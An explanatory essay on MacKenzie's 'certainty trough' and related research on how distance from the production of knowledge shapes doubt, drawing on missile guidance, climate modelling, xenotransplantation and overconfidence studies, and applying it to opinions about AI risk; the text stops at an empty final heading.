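# The certainty trough and opinions about AI risk

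## MacKenzie's study of missile accuracy and the certainty trough

The certainty trough is a curve that relates how much people doubt a technology to how far they are from the work that produces knowledge about it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, drew it at the end of the Cold War to explain a dispute over nuclear missiles. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) follows the guidance of ballistic missiles through several generations of weapons and draws on 140 interviews with engineers, air force and navy officers, and defence officials up to the rank of secretary. The engineers closest to the measurements had more doubts about accuracy than the officers and managers who relied on the results. Doubt was high again among people who opposed the missiles or wanted a different weapon. The curve is named for the dip in doubt among the officers and managers.

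People who argue about advanced AI range from those who train the systems to those who have only read about them. Some are nearly sure that the technology will end in catastrophe, and others are nearly sure that it will not. As with missile accuracy, it would be useful to know whether either kind of confidence is more common at a particular distance from the work. Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, a short note on the book, named AI among the technologies to which MacKenzie's ideas might apply. Applying them takes some care, because the curve is based on one case and reflects some of its peculiarities.

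### What a test flight could show

An intercontinental missile is under power for only the first few minutes of its flight. After that its warheads fall freely through space and back into the atmosphere, and nobody can correct their course. Accuracy depends on getting speed and direction right before the engine stops, without any signal from outside. Gyroscopes track the missile's orientation, accelerometers register its thrust, and a computer adds up the readings to work out its position. An article in The New York Review of Books in November 1980 compared the precision that American strategists took for granted to that of a gunner who could put a shell within a yard of a target thirty miles away, with no ranging shots.

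The standard measure of missile accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. For the Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile of the time, the official figure was 200 yards, close enough to threaten a buried missile silo. The figure mattered so much because it affected whether one side could hope to destroy the other's missiles on the ground in a first strike.

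But warheads can fall in a tight cluster and still miss. The distance between the centre of the cluster and the target is the bias, and a large bias makes a small scatter nearly useless. The Review cited a rough estimate that a single band of jet stream wind would push a warhead 1,065 feet, or 355 yards, off target. If a missile's warheads scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, with half landing within 200 yards of the centre of the cluster, a bias of 355 yards means that only about one in ten will land within 200 yards of the silo.

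Nobody could measure the bias that missiles would have in a war, because they would have flown north from operational silos over an untested route. The Air Force fired its test missiles from east to west, from Vandenberg in California to Kwajalein lagoon in the Marshall Islands. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and former presidential science adviser, described the testing procedure to the Review. Engineers measured how far each shot fell from the target, adjusted the gyroscopes or accelerometers to compensate, and repeated this until the shots landed on target. A new model on the same range, or the same missile on a slightly different range, would then show a new bias that nobody had calculated beforehand.

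Engineers therefore had to infer how accurate a missile would be in war from models of its parts and test shots over a different route. They estimated how far each gyroscope and accelerometer might drift, how wrong their map of the earth's gravity might be along the northern route, and how the air might affect a falling warhead, then combined these errors into a predicted miss distance. Each estimate was uncertain. Accelerometers do not register gravity, for instance, so the computer has to add its pull from stored data, and an error in the data causes an error in position. The density of the upper atmosphere varies with the season, the hour and the activity of the sun. One proposed remedy for the gravity problem was an instrument that would measure gravity in flight. The Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts had a large working model, but according to the Review even scientists close to the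 project doubted that anyone could build one small and sturdy enough to use.

### Who doubted, and who did not

People further from the test range had fewer doubts. When the Review's writers put Garwin's points to the Pentagon, Colonel Alan MacLaren of the Air Force, who worked in the office for strategic and space systems, replied that gravity and atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". He accepted that these sources of error existed and trusted that the programme had dealt with them.

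An older story in the same article shows how a manager can gain and then lose that kind of trust. In January 1967 Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank, who had taken over the Minuteman programme the previous summer, told a Pentagon meeting that on arrival he had heard it was the best programme in the Air Force and had no problems. By the time of the meeting he knew that about 40 percent of the new Minuteman II missiles were out of action, and further questions revealed that the guidance systems had failed. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force official who was there, told the story in a memoir. The episode concerned reliability (whether a missile would work at all) rather than accuracy, but managers learned about both from briefings that other people had tidied.

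They also had a stake in missile accuracy, because the Air Force's claim to a special role for its missiles rested on it. The Navy's submarine missiles were safe from surprise attack, but strategists thought them too inaccurate for anything smaller than a city. An officer who conceded Garwin's point would have given up much of the Air Force's mission.

Not everyone in the middle was confident, though. Few people relied on the missile figures more than James Schlesinger did as secretary of defense, yet in 1974 he told a Senate subcommittee in secret testimony that tests from the western range were "not really very helpful" for working out accuracy against the Soviet Union. One exception doesn't disprove a tendency, but his case makes it hard to infer a person's place on the curve from their job title.

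Time's *Defense* (1964) reported that General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command in the early 1960s, was certain American missiles would hit 90 percent of the targets. But in the same article he spoke of "many voids in our knowledge" about what the Minuteman could do in operation. The two statements are compatible because the first was about a whole arsenal, with as many as six missiles trained on one target and bombers to follow, and the second was about a single weapon. How sure a person sounds depends heavily on which claim they are asked about, so comparisons between groups can easily go wrong when each group is in effect answering a different question.

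Power was speaking during an election fight. Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona, who became the Republican candidate for president in 1964 and was a general in the Air Force Reserve, accused the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, of promising more than the missiles could deliver. The public test record gave Goldwater some support. Time counted 137 successes in 199 firings of the Atlas missile and 45 in 65 for the Minuteman, about 69 percent in both cases, generally under favourable conditions. Only one American missile, a Polaris, had flown with a nuclear warhead. Realtime1960s' *Goldwater Hits McNamara in Detroit* reports a speech in which Goldwater tied his doubts about the missiles to his belief that the country needed manned bombers for a flexible defence. That August, in Realtime1960s' *Robert McNamara Q&A on National Defense* (1964), McNamara replied with an assurance that the strategic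 forces were sufficient and would remain so through the 1970s.

A 2007 post on a discussion group's blog, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"*, describes Goldwater as campaigning against the missiles' supposed accuracy. Time's *Republicans* reported a narrower doubt. He asked whether silo doors and other equipment on the ground would survive a nuclear attack, but did not question the missiles once they were in flight. His concern about silos was different from the engineers' worries about bias.

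By 1980, people with quite different politics were using the engineers' uncertainty to support their positions. The Carter administration wanted a new mobile missile, the MX, because it feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the existing ones in their silos. If nobody could count on such accuracy, the danger was smaller and the case for the MX was weaker. *First strike*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined the testing record and the odds of a miss and found little reason for confidence that such an attack would work. The technical doubts were real, but they did not settle which policy to support, and people used them to argue for several. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's list of these causes: manned bombers, cancellation of the MX, radio guidance and larger warheads.

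### The shape of the curve

MacKenzie summarised this in a diagram. The vertical axis shows uncertainty about the missiles' accuracy, and the horizontal axis shows three groups of people. Those directly involved in producing knowledge about accuracy are on the left. Those committed to the missile programme who use that knowledge without producing it are in the middle. Those alienated from the institutions behind the programme, or committed to a different technology, are on the right. The line starts high, falls in the middle and rises again. Certainty is therefore greatest in the trough, though readers sometimes take the name to mean the opposite.

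The three groups' levels of doubt have different explanations. Producers doubt because they see the faults and know how much adjustment and estimation goes into a figure like 200 yards. The middle-distance group doubts less because it sees the figure without most of that history, and its members have tied careers, budgets and war plans to the programme. Outsiders like Goldwater have a motive to look for weaknesses and no loyalty to the programme, and they can draw on the producers' own reservations.

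MacKenzie returned to the idea eight years later in *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998). He wrote that the common expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most while the ignorant fear it was too simple. Several pieces of research suggested a more complicated pattern, which his figure showed "schematically". The diagram has no units. MacKenzie drew the line to fit what he had learned from interviews and documents, not by putting one question to a sample of people at each distance and plotting their answers. The figure therefore doesn't show how deep the trough is, where it begins or how many managers are in it. The trough is a hypothesis supported by a detailed case study, and some later researchers have disputed its shape. One of them, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, argued from fieldwork among climate modellers that producers are not always good judges of their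 own uncertainties.

*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* clearly describes a separate problem with the horizontal axis. The axis partly measures closeness to the production of knowledge, but a person's position on it also depends on politics, such as which branch of the military they serve in, whether they are running for president, and how they think the Cold War should go. Goldwater, a senator and reserve general, knew more about strategic weapons than almost any voter, but he is at the far right of the diagram because of his attachment to bombers. A shopkeeper who had never thought about missile guidance was much further from the work, yet has no clear place on the diagram.

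If allegiance alone explains the rise in doubt on the right side of the curve, then doubt need not rise with distance, and uninvolved people might be as trusting as the generals or have no opinion. Any test of the curve has to separate outsiders who are uninvolved from those who are hostile or back a rival. It should also look for allegiance elsewhere on the axis, since engineers have employers and loyalties too.

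The vertical axis also needs correcting. A critic who is convinced that the missiles would miss is certain, but MacKenzie's curve counts such a critic as highly uncertain because it measures uncertainty about the programme's claim that the missiles are accurate. If the axis instead measured how unsure people say they are about whether the missiles are accurate, the fiercest critics would drop to the bottom of the diagram, level with the most confident generals, and only the undecided would stay high. We cannot tell from the missile case how much of the curve's rise on the right would remain.

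### Distance lends enchantment

MacKenzie was modifying an older idea of Harry Collins, that scientific findings look more certain to people further from the research. Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff, had studied physicists' search for gravitational waves since the 1970s. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) trace his phrase for the idea, "distance lends enchantment", to his 1985 book *Changing Order*. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch compare the effect to how people separated from those they love remember why they love them and forget their faults.

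Collins and Pinch also discuss the United States' use of Patriot missiles against Iraqi Scuds in the Gulf War of 1991. The first reports gave the Patriot a perfect score. As government agencies enquired more carefully, the figure fell to 60 percent, then to 25 percent "with confidence", then to 9 percent "with complete confidence", and finally to one Scud in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. Collins and Pinch caution that the low figures count only the Scuds that investigators could be confident the Patriots had destroyed, and that the true number may have been higher. Closer inspection lowered certainty about the Patriot's success without showing that the weapon had failed.

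Collins had seen the same effect on television. *Certainty and the Public Understanding of Science* (Gina, 2008) summarises a 1987 article in which he compared two BBC programmes. The first, on the Shroud of Turin, reconstructed laboratory work after the event and showed the scientists reaching their conclusions about traces of blood almost at once. For the second, a crew followed physicists in Geneva as they searched for new particles, and found that the crucial step was a group of people declaring themselves confident on the basis of five candidate events in a thousand million collisions. Although the second film still ended by announcing success, Collins wrote that proximity had released the programme-makers from their enchantment.

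Collins and Evans give two reasons for the effect. First, the scientists who do the experiments in a disputed area, whom they call the core-set, constantly hear one another's objections and are slow to become certain. Everyone else learns about the dispute through journals, colleagues and the press, which have to condense and simplify. Second, decision-makers have no use for small uncertainties, because a government either funds a line of research or does not. Once officials have acted, their decision makes the remaining doubts harder to maintain, even among the scientists.

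Both reasons also apply to MacKenzie's managers and officers, and the two accounts agree as far as the middle of the curve. In Collins and Evans's diagrams, scientists outside the core-set add a point of complete certainty to the research, and the public then inherits it. Doubt therefore falls with distance from the core-set and stays low, whereas on MacKenzie's curve it rises again. Collins and Evans acknowledge the difference in a note, where they credit MacKenzie with the point that uncertainty and opposition can grow once science enters policy-making. They also say that their own pattern fails when a dispute becomes public before the core-set has settled it, because people who expect finished science see researchers contradicting one another and stop treating them as a source of confidence. The argument about AI risk has been public from an early stage, so doubt about it may not simply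 decline with distance from the research.

Collins later described his idea in a way that brings it closer to MacKenzie's. In *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (Physics Today, 2015), he said that scientific work looks "more decisively perfect—or wrong" from further away. On this version, distance removes doubt but doesn't determine which side a person takes. A senator who is sure the missiles will fail and a colonel who is sure they will work are both enchanted, in Collins's sense. MacKenzie's right-hand zone and Collins's outer ring could contain the same people, with MacKenzie recording their opposition and Collins their certainty.

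### Certainty, fear and the question about AI

Anyone looking for these patterns in opinions about AI first needs to distinguish certainty, calibration and fear, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. Suppose an engineer and a newspaper columnist each make twenty forecasts about whether a new AI model will pass a safety test. The engineer says 60 percent every time and the columnist says 95. The columnist expresses more certainty, and would express just as much by saying 5 percent. The models pass in twelve of the engineer's cases and fourteen of the columnist's. The engineer's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and events, is perfect, because twelve in twenty is 60 percent. The columnist was right more often than not but is overconfident, because only 70 percent of the models passed. The forecasts don't show how afraid either person is. The engineer may lose sleep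 over a 40 percent chance of failure while the columnist has no interest in the result.

Certainty and fear are especially easy to confuse when moving from missiles to AI. People who had confidence in a missile believed that it worked, so confidence in the technology went together with certainty about the claim. With AI, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent has no confidence in the technology but is as certain as someone who puts it at 1 percent. People who are almost certain of catastrophe therefore belong at the same height on the curve as people who are almost certain it won't happen, and a survey finding that one group worries more than another does not show which group is more certain.

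Among the groups to compare, engineers at the AI companies are the clearest producers, because they build, train and test the systems. Academic AI researchers know the methods, though many have never worked on the largest models. Scholars in adjacent fields such as philosophy, economics and security studies mostly use other people's results. So do commentators, including journalists, investors and campaigners, many of whom also speak for one side. Most of the public is uninvolved, and part of it is hostile to the companies. The same mixture made MacKenzie's right-hand zone hard to interpret. Researchers at University College London have already applied the trough to AI in a survey.

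If MacKenzie's pattern holds, engineers should sound unsure, the scholars and commentators who rely on their work should sound surest, whether or not they think AI is dangerous, and people further from the research should sound less sure. If Collins is right, certainty should rise with distance from the laboratories and stay high. Distance may also matter little, and people's certainty may depend instead on their loyalties or temperament.

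AI producers also resemble the missile producers in the limits of what they can test. Engineers at an AI company can test the systems they have, but those tests don't cover a catastrophe that a later, more capable system might cause, much as tests over the Pacific range didn't cover the northern route. An engineer who puts a probability on such a catastrophe is extrapolating like everyone else, though with better data about existing systems.

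## Fieldwork that tested the pattern on climate models

Myanna Lahsen, the anthropologist who disputed MacKenzie's curve, studied the computer models that scientists use to project how the climate will respond to greenhouse gases. In the missile programme it was fairly easy to tell who produced the knowledge about accuracy and who relied on it, but in climate modelling this was much harder. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Lahsen observed modellers at work and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with, some of them at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. She concluded that distance from the work was too simple a guide to how much people doubt it.

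Much of the fieldwork probably dates from the 1990s. Lahsen finished a doctoral thesis, *Climate Rhetoric*, at Rice University in 1998. From 1995 to 1998, a National Science Foundation grant to Rice paid for what looks like the same research, which compared scientists' positions on climate modelling and the professional backgrounds behind them. Models and modellers have changed a good deal since then.

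### How modellers build and check a climate model

A general circulation model (GCM) is a program that divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. Some important processes, such as those in clouds, are too small for the grid. Clouds can cool the planet by reflecting sunlight or warm it by trapping heat. Yearley (2009) explains in *Sociology and Climate Change after Kyoto* that modellers cannot calculate these effects directly, so they represent them with general parameters. Critics reply that when clouds add to the warming in a model, the modellers decided that result by setting the parameters rather than discovering it.

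The result is also difficult to check, because governments cannot wait fifty years to find out whether a projection was right. Modellers can compare a run with the past climate, but they used their knowledge of that climate to build the model, so a good match is weaker evidence about unprecedented conditions. They can also compare models with one another, and they often treat agreement as a reason for confidence. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree*, objected that agreement justifies less confidence if the models share code or assumptions, and that modellers had not worked out how independent their models were.

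### Producers who are also users

A modern climate model has more than a million lines of code and draws on dozens of scientific subfields. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), no individual scientist fully understands its inner workings. Someone who writes the sea-ice code is a producer of that part and a user of the rest, and has to take the cloud code largely on trust. In the blog post *Cultures of simulations vs. cultures of calculations revisited*, a climate modeller who came from computational physics asks whether someone running a simulation understands what is happening inside it, and whether anyone could know this in detail.

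MacKenzie's horizontal axis measures distance from a single site of production, but Lahsen found that GCMs have several, so these people have no good place on it. A scientist can be at the centre of the work on oceans and at middle distance from the work on clouds. That scientist's certainty about a projection of global warming will mix first-hand knowledge of one component with second-hand confidence in the others.

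Builders also differ in what they want a model for. Yearley describes work by the sociologist Simon Shackley, who distinguished two groups of climate modellers. One group was trying to build the most comprehensive model possible. The other wanted a usable account of long-term trends quickly, so that policymakers could have projections, and tended to treat the climate as a closed box that exchanges energy with space. A missing process inside the box would presumably trouble the first group more, even though both groups are producers by any ordinary definition.

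### Faults that modellers did not want to see

Lahsen's most direct challenge to the trough came from a group of NCAR meteorologists who had trained in analysing observed weather and wanted a chance to check the models against it. In a passage reprinted in Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), Lahsen reports that they complained of the modellers' "fortress mentality". One said the developers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". She took the criticism to suggest that people further from a model's development sometimes know of limitations that modellers are "unwilling, and perhaps unable, to countenance".

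If these close users did doubt the models more than the builders, the left side of MacKenzie's curve is the wrong shape. Doubt would be moderate among the builders, highest among the close users and lower among people who take the results from a report. The evidence for this is thin. The meteorologists had a grievance because they felt shut out, and their complaint about closed minds does not identify a fault that the modellers had missed.

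Lahsen reads the trough as implying that producers are the best judges of their own technology. But MacKenzie's diagram shows only how much each group doubts, and an engineer with many doubts can still overlook the fault that matters. So one could accept the curve and still agree with Lahsen that producers may judge badly.

The obvious reason that the builders of a model would doubt it less than their neighbours do is attachment. They have put years into one program and their reputations depend on it. In *Mind the hubris*, Puy and Saltelli (2022) list "model attachment" among four practical dangers of making models ever more detailed. Modellers also spend so much time with a simulated climate that they can begin to treat it as the real one. Lahsen recorded a joke among modellers about a "dream button" for blowing up a satellite when its data contradicted their model, and suggested that the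 joke might show they recognised this tendency in themselves.

John Fleck's blog post *Trusting the Models* (Inkstain, 2006), about Lahsen's paper, gives a published example of the substitution. Hunt and Elliott had simulated the climate of the Yucatán to see whether drought could have contributed to the collapse of the Classic Maya. They carefully discussed the model's shortcomings, including its failure to reproduce the observed range of sea temperatures during El Niño, but then wrote that their figures "confirm" that severe rainfall shortages are characteristic of the region. Fleck pointed out that the figures showed shortages in the model. A reader defended the sentence because the simulated droughts matched the physical traces of real ones. Fleck conceded that he had picked one slip from a mostly careful paper, but it was made by the same researchers who had expressed doubt about the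 model.

Scientists can distrust a measurement without being attached to a model, however. Climate Audit, a blog hostile to much mainstream climate science, discussed Lahsen's paper alongside a US government report on temperatures in the tropics. In models, the air several kilometres up warmed faster than the surface, but measurements showed the opposite. The report favoured measurement error as the explanation, although it called the issue open. The blog saw this as a case of scientists trusting their models over observations.

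A comment signed by Isaac Held, a climate modeller at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, gave another reason to doubt the measurements. Models, simple theory and observations all agree that when El Niño temporarily warms the tropics, the upper air warms more than the surface. Held saw no obvious reason why longer-term warming would be different, unless something else was affecting the upper air. Someone who heard only that modellers distrusted the data could not have told whether they were defending their work or reasoning from good evidence.

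Held also wrote that some modellers oversell their research, others are "exceptionally modest and even overly critical", and most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. One modeller in Lahsen's own material warned that people in the field get a bad name by "pretending to believe what your model gives – or, even, really believing it!" Modellers also readily admit in public that models are imperfect. Gavin Schmidt (2013), in *On mismatches between models and observations*, called it a truism that all models are wrong. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land* describes an anthropologist's conversations with climate scientists and policymakers in 2019, and reports that even people who work closely with the models recognise that the models are likely to be wrong.

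These admissions are about models in general, so a modeller could make them and still have great faith in their own model. A reader of Inkstain guessed that modellers who are uncritical of their own model are probably quite critical of everyone else's, and that competition between models keeps the field honest even when individuals lose perspective. If so, a modeller's doubt might increase with distance from their own model, at least as far as a rival laboratory's, which is the opposite of what Collins would expect.

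Lahsen wrote that modellers "do not necessarily have a consistent, 'healthy skepticism'" about their models. When another blog turned this into a claim that they had an unhealthy belief in them, she objected. In a comment on Inkstain, she said that the same is true of people who use all kinds of theories and models, and that scientists who work mainly with observations have no privileged access to reality either.

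### What scientists tell policymakers

Lahsen also worried that opponents of climate policy would exploit her paper, and Climate Audit's treatment of it suggests she had reason to. Climate scientists who discuss uncertainty in public take a similar risk. They have to admit enough uncertainty to avoid misleading people, but not so much that officials may decide the science is not worth using.

Shackley and Wynne (1996), in *Representing uncertainty in global climate change science and policy*, found that uncertainty tends to weaken the authority of climate science, but not in any simple proportion. The effect depends largely on how scientists talk about the uncertainty. Scientists use what Shackley and Wynne call "boundary-ordering devices", ways of speaking that reconcile doubt with authority. Scientists and officials both accept such a phrase at a general level but give it different meanings,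 so they can cooperate without first settling how serious the doubt is.

The standard estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, seems to have worked in a similar way. Yearley reports a 1998 study in which Shackley, Wynne and two Dutch colleagues examined why the estimate had stayed between 1.5°C and 4.5°C for two decades while the science grew enormously. They attributed this partly to the sociology of the scientific community. The range was wide enough for scientists with different views to accept it with little friction, but it also tacitly excluded more catastrophic outcomes. Modellers could read it as an admission of ignorance while officials could take it as setting firm upper and lower limits.

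Someone trying to place scientists on MacKenzie's vertical axis would therefore need to know whom the scientists were addressing. A published range may also not represent any one person's view. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, scientists discuss the findings and government representatives negotiate the wording before the chapter summaries are agreed. The certainty expressed in those summaries results partly from diplomacy, and individual contributors may be more or less sure than the text they signed implies.

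### Promising in public, doubting in private

Researchers with a new technology to sell have a stronger reason to leave out doubt than climate scientists, who have to admit it while keeping their authority. Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology attract money and allies before there is a working product. The Expectations Network, founded in 2002, describes early hype as often out of all proportion to what follows (*About the network*). *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is an editorial on the field in a management journal.

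*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), an earlier study in the same journal, applied MacKenzie's trough directly. It drew on interviews with British researchers, surgeons, regulators and others about xenotransplantation, which means transplanting animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s many of them had expected it soon. Genetic engineers thought they could mark pig tissue with human attributes so that the recipient's immune system would accept it, and one company expected clinical trials in 1996. A regulator recalled that the official committee had included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone was thinking about whole organs. Ten years later the trials had not led to routine transplants, further immune barriers had appeared, and most of the interviewees thought their earlier hopes had been naive.

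Brown and Michael found the pattern that MacKenzie would predict. People close to the laboratory work knew more of the uncertainties than people waiting to use the results. But the same scientists made strong claims in public when they needed investment, and one biotechnology researcher said that "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael argue that a scientist can be both a researcher who produces the knowledge and an entrepreneur who uses it to raise money, and can move between the top of the curve and the bottom of the trough without feeling any contradiction.

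Collins had explained how caveats disappear once a finding leaves the laboratory. Brown and Michael found in their interviews that some had disappeared before then. A researcher who gives outsiders a confident forecast may be promoting their work, and could privately be much less confident. Funders can add to the pressure to sound confident. Winsberg (2026), in *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, argues that they now demand results that climate researchers cannot deliver.

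The interviewees disagreed about whether stem cells, then the newest hope, would disappoint as xenotransplantation had. A researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, which had cloned Dolly the sheep, expected them to run into the "same brick walls". A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology of xenotransplantation said stem cells should meet fewer obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a human being was unnatural. The surgeon had seen xenotransplantation fail at close range but attributed the failure to the use of pigs. It had not made the surgeon cautious about stem cells, a related field that the surgeon knew less closely.

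Brown and Michael also thought that the trough had narrowed over time. As setbacks accumulated, fewer people remained confident about xenotransplantation, and doubt spread to potential users such as kidney patients' groups. MacKenzie's diagram cannot show this change because it depicts a single point in time. The evidence for the change is largely people's memories, and the surgeon admitted to "being wise after the event". The spread of doubt also did not prove the doubters right in the long run, since in 2022 surgeons in Baltimore transplanted a heart from a genetically modified pig into a living patient.

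### How much the fieldwork can establish

Interviews and observation are good for finding causes that a questionnaire would miss. A survey that asked modellers to rate their confidence from one to ten would not have picked up the dream button or the meteorologists' resentment, and it might have recorded the entrepreneur's answer without the researcher's. Fieldwork can also refute the rule that producers are the best judges in every case, because a few clear exceptions are enough to do so.

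Lahsen's study cannot establish how common the exceptions are. Like MacKenzie, she did not ask a sample of each group the same question, so we can't calculate what share of modellers were too sure of themselves or how their average doubt compared with the meteorologists'. Held's modest modellers and Lahsen's attached ones may both be typical of some laboratories. Judging that a modeller is not sceptical enough also requires a view of how much scepticism the model deserves, and nobody had one yet on many questions about the future climate.

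### More than one kind of distance

Lahsen asked for an account of uncertainty that has more dimensions than MacKenzie's and allows for change. Some of those dimensions follow from the cases above, since a person's doubt about a model can depend on which part of it they built, how much they have invested in it, who is listening and how long the technology has been around. These factors are different from the person's distance from the model, although each may correlate with it.

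Lahsen's other research suggests that factors besides distance from the research shape the views of people outside the field. *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics* (Lahsen 2005) treats unequal access to money and the media as an obstacle to democratic debate about climate science in the United States. Doubt among the American public may therefore depend partly on who could pay to spread it. Lahsen also studied three eminent physicists, including Frederick Seitz, who joined the conservative campaign against environmental policy. In *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen* (2008), a notice on Roger Pielke's blog, she described her account of their motives as more multifaceted than those generally available. It would make little sense to reduce her cultural and historical analysis to each man's distance from climate research.

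The same complications are likely among people who work on AI. An engineer who trains a large model may know its faults well, rely on another team for safety tests, own shares in the company and speak more freely to colleagues than to a newspaper. An outside evaluator may notice something the engineer has stopped seeing. To compare their certainty fairly, a researcher would have to ask both about the same claim in the same setting, and record what each had worked on and what each stood to lose.

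## Psychological studies of partial knowledge and overconfidence

MacKenzie's officers had careers tied to the missile, and Brown and Michael's biotechnologists had investors to impress. People who know a little about a subject might be overconfident even without such motives, because they may be worse than both novices and experts at noticing what they don't know. Psychologists have looked for this pattern among members of the public, mostly by comparing how sure people are with how well they do on a quiz.

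### Wrong answers and "don't know"

In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023), Simone Lackner, Frederico Francisco, Cristina Mendonça and colleagues reported this association from four large surveys in Europe and the United States, spanning 30 years. In Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), Joana Gonçalves-Sá, who led the research, put the total at about 90,000 questionnaires. *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2020), an early version of the analysis by Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, used only the European data, which came from 84,469 interviews in 34 countries between 1989 and 2005. Interviewers asked up to 13 questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms and whether antibiotics kill viruses. People could always reply "don't know".

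Many studies of overconfidence ask people how well they think they did, often compared with others. Lackner and colleagues avoided this. They reasoned that someone with perfect insight would answer the questions they knew and say "don't know" to the rest. A wrong answer therefore suggests that the person thought they knew and was mistaken, and the ratio of wrong answers to "don't knows" measures overconfidence. Suppose three people take a quiz of ten true-or-false questions:

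| | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Questions answered | Wrong answers per "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Carla | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Ana knows little and mostly admits it. Ben knows more but almost never says "don't know", so he is the most overconfident. Carla answered the most questions, so in that sense she is the most confident, but she was nearly always right.

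The European data were similar. Francisco and colleagues fitted the curve c = −k² + 2k + 0.1, where k is the share of questions a person got right and c is, roughly, the share they would answer. Subtracting k from c leaves the share they got wrong, −k² + k + 0.1, which is largest when k is one half. At that point people got about 35 percent of the questions wrong and said "don't know" to only 15 percent. The coefficients are rounded, and near the top of the scale c rises above 1, which is impossible for a share. But confidence grew faster than knowledge in all 34 countries.

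Overconfidence peaked in the middle, but the fitted curve for confidence, c, keeps rising up to the people who got everything right. If we treat a low quiz score as a stand-in for distance, this matches the right half of MacKenzie's curve, where doubt rises with distance, but not the left half, because the best-informed people in the surveys doubted least. However, the quiz was a poor test of the left half because all its questions had settled answers. Someone who learns more physics becomes rightly surer about the size of an electron, but may become less sure about a question that physicists still argue over.

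Guessing also complicates the result. Suppose a fourth person, Dev, knows no science but guesses every answer because he hates to admit ignorance. On average, he gets five right and five wrong. The scoring places him beside Ben at intermediate knowledge, with even more overconfidence. Some of the peak may therefore come from people like Dev, who have no knowledge, rather than from people misled by partial knowledge. Gonçalves-Sá told Nautilus that men were more likely never to say "don't know", which suggests that willingness to guess depends on more than knowledge.

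The team also checked the result with a new survey, a reanalysis of other researchers' data and two direct measures of confidence, according to *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from LIP, the Portuguese physics laboratory where Gonçalves-Sá works. Confidence again rose faster than knowledge. Guessers who admitted to low confidence when asked directly would have lowered the average confidence among people with middling knowledge, so guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers cautioned that their measure might not work for other subjects or where wrong answers carry a heavy penalty, and that they had not shown what causes what.

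### Opinions at middling knowledge

People with intermediate knowledge also had the least positive attitudes to science. In the European surveys, this pattern appeared across separate statements rather than on a single scale of attitudes to science. Francisco and colleagues found that people's answers to ten statements about science were only weakly related, and that no single underlying attitude accounted for as much as a fifth of the variation.

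One statement was that knowing about science is not important in daily life. Among people who took a side, agreement fell steadily as knowledge increased, at a rate of 57 percentage points from the bottom of the quiz scale to the top. When the researchers included people who gave a neutral answer or said "don't know", agreement first rose with knowledge and then fell, because many of the least knowledgeable people had no opinion.

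Francisco and colleagues modelled this by multiplying the confidence curve by a straight line on which hostility declines as knowledge grows. If hostility is 1 − k, where k is the share of questions answered correctly, the product peaks when k is about 0.4. In this model, negative opinions are most common among people who know enough to have an opinion but not enough to have a favourable one. Agreement that science makes life healthier and easier kept rising with knowledge, so the middle group was not just more opinionated in every direction.

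This suggests how the people MacKenzie's diagram leaves out might respond, such as a shopkeeper who has never thought about missile guidance. If they resemble the lowest scorers in the European surveys, many would say they don't know. Uncertainty could then be high among people far from the research even if they have no loyalty to a rival technology, and a survey that excluded undecided respondents would miss it.

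### How beginners become too sure

Surveys measure the knowledge and confidence people already have, so they can't show whether a little learning made anyone overconfident. Sanchez and Dunning instead studied people as they learned. In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants had to work out from experience how uncertain clues predicted an outcome, for example by diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. They did not start out overconfident, but after a few cases their confidence quickly rose well above their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning called a "beginner's bubble".

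Participants became overconfident because they hastily built theories about how to do the task from a handful of cases, and those theories were full of errors. Later cases challenged the theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as performance slowly improved, then started to rise again. The two remaining studies found a similar pattern in how people of different ages rated their own financial literacy. Ratings surged among young adults, levelled off and rose again late in life, while actual financial knowledge grew slowly and steadily.

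The learning studies make the middle peak in overconfidence more believable, because the same people went from modest confidence to overconfidence within one task. They offer less support for a trough, because confidence stopped rising for a while among more experienced learners but did not fall back to where it started. If MacKenzie's engineers doubted more than the officers, something besides practice must have increased their doubts, and their knowledge of the untested northern route is a good candidate.

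### The strongest opponents of scientific consensus

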